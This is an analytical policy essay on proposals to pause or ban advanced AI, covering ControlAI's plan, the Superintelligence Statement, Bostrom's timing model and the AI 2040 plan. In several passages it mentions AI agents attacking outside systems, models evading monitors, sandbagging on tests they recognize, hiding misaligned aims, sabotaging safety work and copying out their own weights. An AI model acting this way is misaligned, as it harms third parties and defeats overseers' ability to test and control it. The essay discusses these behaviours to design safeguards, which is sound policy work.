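The pauses of 2026 never tested whether companies would stop building models that work well, as a treaty would require. OpenAI paused because its agents were attacking other people's computers and its security needed repair, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it would have been a worse product for users. Each time, the company expected to continue once it had fixed the problem. An agreement would be hardest to maintain when a developer had a more capable model that passed every safety test and that customers wanted, but the law still prohibited it.

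The pauses show that a company can halt its most advanced training within days, keep some safety research going and restart later without losing its business. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion soon after its 11-day pause. Governments that want the power to order a halt therefore have no reason to accept the excuse that training can't be interrupted. However, an 11-day pause is little guide to the cost of a ten-year one, in which investors would have to give up the profits they expected from better models.

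If competition was the main reason these pauses were brief, companies might accept a much longer one that bound all of them. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and Anthropic's change of policy in February shows how much this matters to companies. A binding agreement would hold the rivals back too. It could also require every company to run monitoring, so that careful companies no longer had to give up a fifth more computing power than careless ones.

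But states also compete, and no regulator has authority over them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. That 22-day delay was a minor lapse for a company acting voluntarily, but under a treaty the other parties would have spent three weeks believing that a rival had stopped when it had not. They would need their own way to check, such as inspectors in the data centers or meters on the chips. The invited evaluators of 2026 are a partial precedent, since they showed that outsiders can study a company's most sensitive records without publishing its secrets. A government would find it much harder to give a rival state's inspectors the same access, especially to military projects.

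The accord of 29 September does not address this problem. Its signatories are American companies and the American president, and it sets no limit on capability. A later US government might agree to slow AI, but while Trump refuses to, the country with many of the leading developers is unlikely to propose a binding limit. The companies have said they favor pacing development, so governments could make the monitoring, reporting and outside investigations of 2026 compulsory. Inspectors would need all three to know whether a company had stopped at human level, though these duties would not themselves make it stop.

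## Prohibiting only superintelligence: the 2025 Statement and A Narrow Path

Monitoring and outside investigation can show a government what a company has built, but someone still has to decide what companies may not build. The most permissive rule would forbid superintelligence and leave human-level AI legal. In 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published A Narrow Path, a detailed plan to prevent superintelligence. In October 2025 hundreds of prominent people called for a prohibition in a one-sentence statement.

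### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre is executive director, organized the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

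The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists many of the first signatories. They include the AI scientists Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, an adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. Tens of thousands more signed later. People who agree on very little else could all sign, partly because the sentence leaves so much unspecified.

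The signatories don't agree on whether they asked for a ban. Russell calls the Statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures, and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bengio talks about what scientists must work out to advance safely toward superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari think nobody needs superintelligence. This disagreement would become apparent as soon as some scientists announced that they had met the first condition. The Statement doesn't say who would decide whether they had, or which public has to agree, though a superintelligence built in one country would affect every other.

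The sentence does not define superintelligence. The press release defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's introduction, quoted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". An AI that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks and did the rest badly would meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition makes clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or people working together. A machine that beats every individual expert may still be far from the DeepMind standard, which requires it to beat tens of thousands of experts at once.

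The Statement sets no limits on AI below superintelligence. A company that took it literally could build a system equal to the best person in every field, run a million copies at 50 times human speed, and set them to work on AI research, provided it stopped before they produced a superintelligence. Few signatories would probably defend that reading, and a public appeal doesn't need the detail of a law. But progress may be fastest between human-level AI and superintelligence, so a legislature that copied the Statement into law would be relying on companies to stop in time.

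The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% said developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The poll doesn't support the conclusion of Max Tegmark, the institute's president, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. People who reject the status quo may want anything from light regulation to a permanent ban. The 64% is a better guide to support for the Statement, although it comes from an organization that campaigns for the policy.

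### The four conditions

*A Narrow Path* begins by noting that nobody knows how to control an entity more intelligent than people, and that developers can't predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be before they build it. ControlAI's staff therefore proposed a three-phase plan meant to deal with the danger for at least 20 years. First, countries would pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Next, international institutions would keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or a rogue project. Finally, researchers would develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to build AI that is safe by design, so that people could have very powerful AI under their control.

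The first phase has four safety conditions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (March 2025), a letter to the White House science office, restates them as legal prohibitions.

| Condition | The prohibition as restated in 2025 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems, particularly ones that people did not write directly | Keeps progress at a pace people can follow |
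| No breakout | AI systems must not escape their environment, or reach outside systems to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even with permission | Keeps a dangerous system where people can switch it off |
| No unbounded AIs | Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a robust safety case about its dangerous abilities | Makes developers work out what a system will do before they use it |
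| No superintelligence | AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks | Sets the limit itself |

The fourth and last prohibition is stricter than its name, because it bans any system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, even slightly. The legal limit therefore lies just above human level, well short of the superintelligence that the plan is meant to prevent. That distance provides some safety margin, but the prohibition does not forbid systems that only equal people, and ControlAI does not consider those safe. Its letter compares building AGI, which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, to building the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

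The other three conditions provide most of the protection. If a regulator had only the fourth, inspectors could test a new model, find that it surpassed people, and declare it illegal, but by then it would exist. With all four in force, the developer would first have to make a safety case, and if it couldn't, the model would be illegal however intelligent it was. Human researchers would have to design the model, so it would probably be a modest step beyond the last one rather than the large jump that millions of AI researchers might produce. If the safety case was wrong and the model was more capable than anyone expected, it would still be confined to computers that the regulator could order the company to shut down. A superintelligence could escape human control only if several of these protections failed.

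How much protection the third condition gives depends on what a regulator accepts as a safety case. ControlAI itself points out that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, so if developers had to prove this in advance, they could train nothing more capable than today's models. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a shorter ControlAI brief for governments in any country, defines a safety case less strictly, as a robust argument that the AI won't use its dangerous abilities. A company could meet that standard with good test results, but a model that recognizes when it is being tested can produce good results without being safe.

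ControlAI's plan is aimed at superintelligence, but its conditions would also require companies to give up part of their existing business. The 30,000 agents that did research and engineering for Anthropic in August 2026 would break the first condition, and a regulator could decide that any agent with unrestricted internet access breaks the second.

### Licenses and compute limits

ControlAI would implement the conditions through a national regulator that issues three kinds of license. Developers would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit procedures for shutting it down. Data centers and cloud companies above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute license, which would require them to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone who built a product on a licensed model would need an application license stating the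 product's purpose, so that nobody could make an approved model much more capable without a new review. The prohibitions would apply even to systems below these thresholds. In the shorter brief, the regulator could punish a developer that violated the prohibitions by withdrawing its licenses, deleting its AI systems or pursuing criminal charges.

The first two thresholds work together. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a data center needs 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. Someone without a compute license would therefore take too long to train a model that requires a training license. But ten such centers working together could do it in about four months if their owner could hide the connection between them.

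The compute threshold is low enough that about 100 modern chips would reach it, if each does 10^15 FLOP/s, so the regulator would have to license many businesses that have no plans to train a leading model. But the threshold would also limit an unlicensed center to between ten and a few hundred copies of a model running at human speed, by Aguirre's figures for text. Neither of ControlAI's proposals caps the number of copies a license holder may run, although its board of experts, which would set the thresholds, could add a cap.

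Twenty years is a long time for a limit set in FLOP to last. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that takes 10^25 operations today would need about 3.5 billion times less computation after 20 years, and one chip could finish it in three seconds. That pace is unlikely to last so long, but even a 1.44-fold yearly gain would cut the computation about 1,500-fold. A single chip could then train the model in eleven weeks, and no regulator could license everyone who owns one.

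An early critic called this the plan's main weakness, because governments can't block better algorithms by monitoring large data centers. The ban on AIs improving AIs would slow algorithmic progress, but human researchers would keep finding and publishing improvements. A government could try to keep such research secret, but the US government would probably have to convince a court that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

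### The dispute over AIs improving AIs

The first of the four conditions, which forbids AI to play a major role in improving AI, drew the most criticism when the plan came out. An assistant such as GitHub Copilot may still correct a programmer's typos or write trivial functions, but a language model may not train itself by adjusting its own parameters. One critic replied that most real work lies between these examples. A function that tries out many training settings is trivial to write, but its whole purpose is to improve an AI system. Programmers also use assistants to write code faster than they could themselves, and it's unclear how much time an assistant must save before its role is major. The critic expected the rule to be far too restrictive if regulators read it strictly and too weak to be useful if they didn't. Companies would also fight it harder than any other part of the plan,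 since it interferes with their main activity.

The same critic doubted that the rule would prevent much. The rule is meant to stop a sudden explosion in AI ability and to keep malicious people from using AI to build dangerous systems faster. The critic thought the first danger was controversial and the second was easier to deal with in other ways.

ControlAI's staff answered that the policy covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing them by hand. An ordinary program that helps to train a model would remain legal, so the rule is less restrictive than it first appears. But a commenter pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system come from optimization. Claude, which writes most of Anthropic's code, does too, so the definition still covers tools that AI companies depend on.

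The critic had the better argument about the burden the rule would impose, and that burden has grown since 2024 because companies now rely on AI for much more of their research. The claim that the rule would prevent little is weaker now, because researchers at the leading companies have since warned of an intelligence explosion and OpenAI has released a model that meets its own "High" threshold for self-improvement. ControlAI could keep most of the rule's benefit by replacing the test of whether AI plays a major role with limits on AI's access to training code and model weights.

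### The legal problem

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on dangerous AI can't depend on the kind of vague definitions that courts often work with. If a court wrongly decides that a killing was manslaughter and not murder, the result is tragic but society survives. Some proposals define the forbidden AI as any that could lead to human extinction. A prosecutor couldn't show that a system met that definition until the harm had happened, when no one would be left to prosecute.

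She wants the law to name precursors, the abilities that make a catastrophe possible, and to hold developers liable for building a system that has them, whatever the developers intended. Her suggested examples are the abilities to replicate without help, gather resources on a large scale, and deceive systematically. Other laws already assign liability this way. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and an American exporter who ships restricted software without a license breaks the law regardless of motive.

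She also expects governments to model a ban on the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems for certain practices, such as social scoring, but doesn't stop them from building the systems. The penalty is usually a fine. Companies would treat the limit as they treat tax law, staying technically legal while achieving much of what the law was meant to prevent. She thinks a ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would be useless here. ControlAI's licenses and criminal penalties meet this part of her objection fairly well.

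The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence by ability, so a court using that description could in principle act before any harm occurred, but only once the system existed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would apply earlier because it also forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence.

She bases her approach on nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile that carries 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The comparison is useful but a little too simple. Inspectors assume that someone could make a bomb with 8 kilograms of plutonium, so they use that figure to judge how much missing material to worry about, not to limit what a country may own. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. More importantly, a model's measured ability depends on the test used,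 unlike the weight of plutonium. She worries that policymakers left to themselves will choose compute thresholds because they are the easiest thing to measure. Companies can exploit those thresholds, but compute is also the closest equivalent AI has to a physical measure like weight.

### A trial rule

The ability to replicate is the easiest of her examples to turn into a law. A first draft might read:

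> No one may release, use or further train an AI system that, in any of 100 official trials, copies itself from a test network to a computer it has no permission to use and starts running there without human help.

This draft has advantages over a ban on superintelligence. It names an act that an inspector can watch for on a closed network, where the act does no harm. A court wouldn't need to consider the developer's intentions or decide what intelligence is.

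Its first weakness is the number of trials. A system that escapes once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of getting through 100 trials without escaping. If a company then ran 30,000 copies and each had one opportunity to escape, about 30 would succeed. Inspectors would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of catching such a system, and more if it escaped less often. They can run that many if each trial is short and cheap.

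A model might also pass because it refuses to copy itself, even though it could. Developers can train a model to refuse, but someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing. The official testers would therefore need permission to retrain the model to try its hardest. They would also need to give it good tools, since the harness made such a difference to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Even then, a model that recognized the test might deliberately fail to copy itself.

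A deeper problem is that a skilled person can do everything the draft forbids. Security specialists break into networks, copy large files and start programs on other people's machines. An AI that does most cognitive work as well as a skilled person will probably be able to do the same, and OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking ability suggests that Astra might already be able to. Capable people can also raise money and tell convincing lies, which are the other suggested precursors. A ban on these abilities would therefore prohibit human-level AI, although it was written only to keep such AI from turning into superintelligence.

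A second draft could let a company keep a system that fails the test but regulate the data center where it runs. For example, the law could limit the data leaving any data center that holds the model's weights to two megabytes per second. Thirty thousand agents that each write 11 tokens a second produce about 1.3 megabytes of text per second, so they could still send out all their work. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, a complete copy would take almost six days to leave, even using the entire connection. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff to suspicious activity within half an hour, so staff should have time to notice the copying.

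This version works much better, because an inspector can put a meter on a cable without understanding the model. But it covers only one danger. A dishonest employee could carry the weights out on a drive. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't need to move their weights, because they could do the damage from inside OpenAI's systems. To prevent such attacks, the law would also have to restrict which outside systems agents can reach, as ControlAI's second condition does, but many customers buy agents because they can use outside systems.

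### The case for a treaty

A national law would not stop a company from moving abroad. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computation, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote it with Akash Wasil a year before ControlAI published its plan. The treaty is meant to let every country share the benefits of safe AI, while preventing anyone from building what the paper calls "godlike" AI until experts and policymakers are confident that it is safe.

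A compute cap measured in FLOP is easier to check than a definition of superintelligence, but governments would have to renegotiate the cap each time better algorithms made it too loose.

ControlAI's 2025 letter also argues that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Governments that believed this would have their own reason to stop, and a treaty would mainly need to assure each of them that the others had stopped too. A government that disagreed would see the treaty as a demand to give up a decisive advantage, and would be tempted to cheat. The case for a treaty therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that nobody could control a superintelligence, and governments don't yet agree on whether anyone could.

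The letter was written for the Trump administration. It describes a deal in which other countries, including China, would accept American standards and pay part of the cost, and those countries would be hard to persuade. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) looked for weaknesses in the plan's six policies and concluded that states would need more incentives to sign. Giftson T also considered the plan's definitions vague, its rules about capabilities technically unsound, and its licensing unfair.

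Another reply, that nobody can ban what doesn't exist, is wrong as a statement about law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there, and many countries forbid human cloning although nobody is known to have done it. An early ban can be easier to agree on, because nobody has to give up something they already own. But lawmakers can't yet describe a superintelligence as exactly as they could describe a warhead in orbit or a cloned child. The reply is therefore a good argument against a law that only names superintelligence, as the Statement does. It has little force against Miotti and Wasil's cap, since large training runs already exist and governments know what they look like.

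The Marketing AI Institute reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects to the Statement for a different reason. He thinks enforcing the ban would require creating an official institution for building superintelligence. A group of governments that already control armies and police would then also control the most powerful technology ever made, which seems to him "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

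Ball is probably wrong about enforcement, because governments enforce their bans on human cloning without running cloning clinics themselves. His worry applies better to lifting the ban. Researchers can do much of the safety work on weaker systems, but if scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe to build, somebody would have to build the first one. ControlAI's plan includes an international laboratory, GUARD, that would develop powerful AI while everyone else is under strict limits. The countries that signed would have to agree on who controlled GUARD long before they knew whether a superintelligence could be safe.

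## Stopping or slowing at human level: Bostrom's timing model and the AI Futures Project's plan

If researchers might one day learn to build superintelligence safely, governments need a level of capability at which to pause AI development until then. Some writers propose pausing at about human level, while researchers study existing systems and use them to make stronger ones safe. Both people who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it could accept such a pause, because it delays superintelligence without ruling it out.

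### The case for waiting there

Safety researchers now study systems that are weaker than the ones they worry about and may work differently. Once a human-level system exists, they can examine its weights, run it in a closed environment and look for failures while they raise its abilities slowly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" then, with very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year.

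The system could also do some of the research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in ten years. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly do it in a few years.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a general argument for this in his essay *AI for AI Safety* (2025). Better AI helps developers build still better AI, but it can also help people make AI safe, and he wants progress on safety to keep up with progress in ability. He thinks there may be a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can contribute a great deal to safety but can't yet overpower humanity if people take precautions. He also warns that people might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, that a misaligned system might sabotage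 the work, and that a system capable enough to help might already be able to escape.

These dangers are smaller when people can check the results, as they could in Anthropic's April experiment, which used a safety problem with a measurable score. Kokotajlo points out that alignment as a whole has no such score, because a misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Human-level AI would probably help a lot with finding security flaws and building monitors, but much less with deciding whether to trust the next system.

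Supporters of a later pause also think it would be easier to agree on. They expect politicians and the public to take the danger more seriously once they see what advanced systems do. And if a rule takes effect only when a system reaches a dangerous level, no company has to give up anything it already sells.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, asking how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence if they consider only their own interests. On an impersonal view, which he leaves for future work, everyone who might be born later also counts, so extinction is a far greater loss and much longer delays can be justified.

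Bostrom's argument starts from the 170,000 people who die every day. A superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them and reverse aging. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a heart patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, building it immediately gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever x is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, building it immediately would raise the average only if x were below 33%.

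Bostrom then lets people wait. Safety research lowers the risk each year, but some people die before they can benefit. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 5% a year, r is about 0.051 and the best wait is 8.8 years.

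| Wait | People alive today who die first | Risk at launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 700 |
| 8.8 years | 20% | 32% | 774 |
| 20 years | 39% | 18% | 713 |
| 40 years | 63% | 6% | 507 |
| Forever | All | None | 40 |

A longer wait makes the launch safer, but fewer of the people alive today survive to see it. The best wait also depends on the pace of safety research, and is longest when that pace is moderate. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that an immediate launch is best. At 10% a year the best wait is about nine years, and at 90% it is less than two, because research soon removes most of the risk.

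Bostrom's other versions change what people value. Some people care less about years in the distant future, which makes them more willing to wait. A better life after superintelligence makes them less willing. His formulas give these results for the same 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
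| People discount the future by 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 3% discount, and life becomes twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| 3% discount, and life becomes ten times as good | About 5 months | 49% |

Bostrom's timing model relies on a guess about how good life with a superintelligence would be, which nobody can measure. Changing that guess alone moves the model's answer from 15 years to five months.

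The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the world's population. With a death rate of 1%, the formula gives a wait of 23 years and a 15% risk at launch. The real rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter than 23 years but still much longer than nine.

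### Why the best pause comes late

In the basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). That threshold is 32% if research cuts the risk by 5% a year and 3.4% if research halves it each year. Suppose a newly built human-level system has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe. People should wait while research is halving the risk each year. If the easy discoveries run out after one year and the annual reduction falls to 5%, the remaining 10% risk is below the new threshold of 32%, so it is best to launch then.

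Bostrom's more detailed model works in much the same way. He divides the time after AGI becomes possible into four stages, each with slower safety progress than the one before, and summarizes the best timing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best pause comes after developers can build AGI but before they deploy it widely, and lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is best to reach AGI faster so that the stage with the fastest safety progress begins sooner.

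This result rests on the safety windfall, which Bostrom assumes and doesn't try to measure. The events of 2026 support that assumption only in part. OpenAI repaired particular faults within weeks once it had real agents to study, but its next models were better at evading some monitors. Bostrom deliberately leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined, so a lawmaker can't take a legal limit from his model. He describes a delay before wide use, during which a company would already have the dangerous system.

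In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and they run a new test each time safety work has cut it by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also depend on the system being unable to influence its own results, which is doubtful for models that recognize when they are being tested.

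Many people would refuse a 32% chance of extinction even if the averages favored it. One critic compared the gamble to killing a large share of humanity so that the rest could prosper. If the share killed equals the risk of extinction, the two are about equally good on a person-affecting view, since each person has the same chance of dying. Most people would call the killing monstrous, and the gamble is worse in one respect, because it could leave nobody alive. Bostrom's comparison to surgery doesn't resolve this objection, because a heart patient decides only for himself.

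Bostrom recognizes that people's interests differ. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose and less time to wait than someone young and comfortable. If governments give extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories recommend, the best launch date moves earlier. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. The reply was that concern for children favors a later launch, but concern for parents an earlier one.

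### How a pause could go wrong

Even where his model supports a pause, Bostrom worries that governments would run it badly. If they paused too early and nothing happened, people might conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance suddenly as soon as the pause ended. A law that exempted national security could move the work into military projects, which are more secretive and more focused on destructive uses.

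A temporary pause might also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrived, the officials in charge could find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if they were neither old nor ill.

The risks depend partly on who does the pausing.

| Who pauses | Advantage | Main dangers |
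|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | Needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up | Leads now last only a few months |
| One government | Can last longer | Bureaucracy, military takeover of the work, a pause that goes on too long |
| Many governments | Can cover military projects too, if inspectors can verify it | Cheating, oppressive enforcement, a permanent ban |

Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive, but a company that is level with its rivals has no lead to use up. In that case, he suggests, the United States and China could both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that the biggest data centers are idle.

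### The AI Futures Project's plan

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a much longer version of this idea. *AI 2040* presents "a recommendation, not a prediction" as a story about the next 14 years. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal begins with the United States and China and later includes every country with a major AI program or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government regulates its own companies, and the others check that it does. Companies may keep improving AI from year to year, but they may not let AI systems set off an intelligence explosion.

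| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 2030 | The machinery for enforcing the deal is ready |
| 2032–33 | The American economy grows by more than 80% a year, despite limits on chips and robots |
| About 2035 | Companies almost stop raising AI's abilities |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend replaces wages |
| 2037–38 | Lie detectors work on AI systems and people, and alignment becomes a mature science |
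| 2040 | People begin to hand control to AI systems that they have good reason to trust |

The plan therefore holds AI at one level for about five years, within a slowdown of about ten years. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040.

That level is higher than "human-level" usually implies. The authors call it "top-expert-dominating AI" because it can match the best human experts at almost all tasks while working faster and more cheaply. In Aguirre's terms, this is full AGI. A billion copies running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 years of thinking in about half a minute. If they could divide the work, they might easily meet the DeepMind researchers' standard for superintelligence.

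The pause doesn't stop the AI population from growing either. Rodriguez and Cox describe a population that doubles once or twice a year, which would multiply it by between 32 and about 1,000 over five years. The governments do limit growth, but the limits are high. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, quotes an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and by Aguirre's estimates for text, those chips could run between 500 million and five billion copies at human speed. If the danger comes from numbers, as Karnofsky thinks, the plan stops well past the point where AI could defeat humanity if it wanted to. The plan relies on safety research to make those systems trustworthy before there are so many of them.

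### How the plan keeps countries honest

Inspectors would start with data centers. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large facilities that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center.

Companies would also have to publish their research, including how they design and train their models. Axios' *First look* reports that Kokotajlo wants them to disclose "everything but the model weights". Conversations with customers would stay private. The AI Futures Project expects this openness to let outside experts look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. It also expects companies to have less reason to race for better algorithms, since rivals could copy them at once. Newcomers could catch up, so no single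 company or country would control all the most capable AI. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests it might be worth giving up several years of slowdown for the better decisions that so many outside auditors would bring.

Openness also helps cheats, because a secret project could use everything the honest companies publish. The authors reply that a project running on smuggled chips would have too little computing power to keep up. One reader calculated from the essay's branch about a secret Chinese project that it would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years to finish what racing companies could do in one, with nearly all the algorithms already public. The answer depends on whether AI research needs huge experiments, which forecasters of an intelligence explosion still dispute. If it does not need them, publishing every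 algorithm could be dangerous.

Even honest countries might disagree about whether someone had broken the pause. A commenter imagined an Indian company that publishes training data meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter, though standard tests don't show it, and they suspect the company's paper leaves out important details. American officials would have to decide whether such evidence was enough to accuse India of cheating, while answering similar complaints about their own companies.

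The plan calls for destroying the data centers built during the slowdown if the deal collapses. The world would keep building chips during that time, so Kokotajlo expects that a race after a collapse would start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side would control kill switches in the other's machines. The switches would have to work almost perfectly. If the world's computing power had grown a hundredfold and the switches destroyed 90% of the new chips, the racers would still have about 11 times as much as when the deal began.

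Tom Davidson, who helped produce Forethought's estimates of an intelligence explosion, thinks this buildup could make things worse than no deal. Without a deal, a shortage of compute might prevent a sudden explosion, but the slowdown would remove that shortage. The LessWrong review answers that the danger depends less on the speed of an explosion than on how well people understand alignment when it starts, and that this understanding should improve every year. Both could be right, so the worst case might be a short deal that collapsed after many chips had been built but before people had learned much about alignment.

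According to the review, the limit on robots will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. China has more robots than the United States, so a limit based on population would reduce China's lead, while one based on the number each country already had would preserve it. The review proposes leaving robots out of the main agreement and addressing them a year or two later.

### Five years or a few months

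Bostrom and Kokotajlo both want to pause once AI has reached roughly this level, but Bostrom usually finds that months or a few years are enough. Kokotajlo thinks three months would obviously be too short. He expects developers to discover several times on the way to superintelligence that they have to stop, reconsider and start a training run again with a different design. He also argues that safe AI would require extra resources, including time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the price of a car, so a company going as fast as possible could not build it.

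Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's plan at roughly 15%. In Bostrom's basic model, a ten-year delay that ended with that risk would give people alive today an average of about 936 more years of life. An immediate launch would do better only if its risk were below about 33%. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions. If he is right about the risks, a long delay is better even for someone who cares only about people alive now. He and Bostrom differ mainly in how quickly they expect research to make AI safe.

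Human-level AI could also improve medicine, so that fewer people die during the wait. Bostrom doubts that it would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. But he calculates that if people could expect a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does today. Such a breakthrough is more likely during five years with expert AI doctors and millions of robots than during a pause of a few months.

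The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt anything like its plan at 5–20%. Kokotajlo accepts the comparison to Russian roulette that Bostrom rejects. He calls even a successful version of the plan "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he considers every alternative worse. The plan may also start too late. In the plan's scenario, governments have until about 2030 to prepare, but by November 2026 the group expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Kokotajlo had already suggested in July that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One of his interim proposals is to make AI companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

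### Whether a later pause is harder

In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that governments shouldn't wait for human-level AI before pausing. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He recommends an essay by Katja Grace in favor of pausing as soon as possible, and adds his own practical argument that a pause will be harder to achieve the longer governments wait.

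He first argues that human-level AI would be worth so much that companies would want to continue and would pay lobbyists to prevent a pause. The AI Futures Project's plan deals with this by letting people get rich from the AI they already have. An economy that nearly doubles every year should satisfy most voters, and the dividend comes to $45,000 a person in 2032. Companies would be harder to satisfy because they would lose their secret methods and much of their market share, and would still expect to earn more from a stronger system.

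Dickens also argues that an AI able to speed up safety research could speed up research on more capable AI, and would probably be better at it because capability gains are easier to measure. If a person in a garage with the latest model could do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find illegal research. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's sweet spot, because a pause may be hardest to enforce just when AI is most useful for safety.

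The LessWrong reviewer discusses Plan S, a near-total halt that the AI Futures Project considers the best alternative to its own plan. He thinks a government could enforce the halt better if it had more advanced AI when the halt began, because slowing AI research tenfold would take intrusive surveillance with AI's help. But he expects only a fairly short period between AI becoming good enough to enforce such a slowdown and it being too late for a slowdown to prevent disaster, and he doubts that governments could time the halt well.

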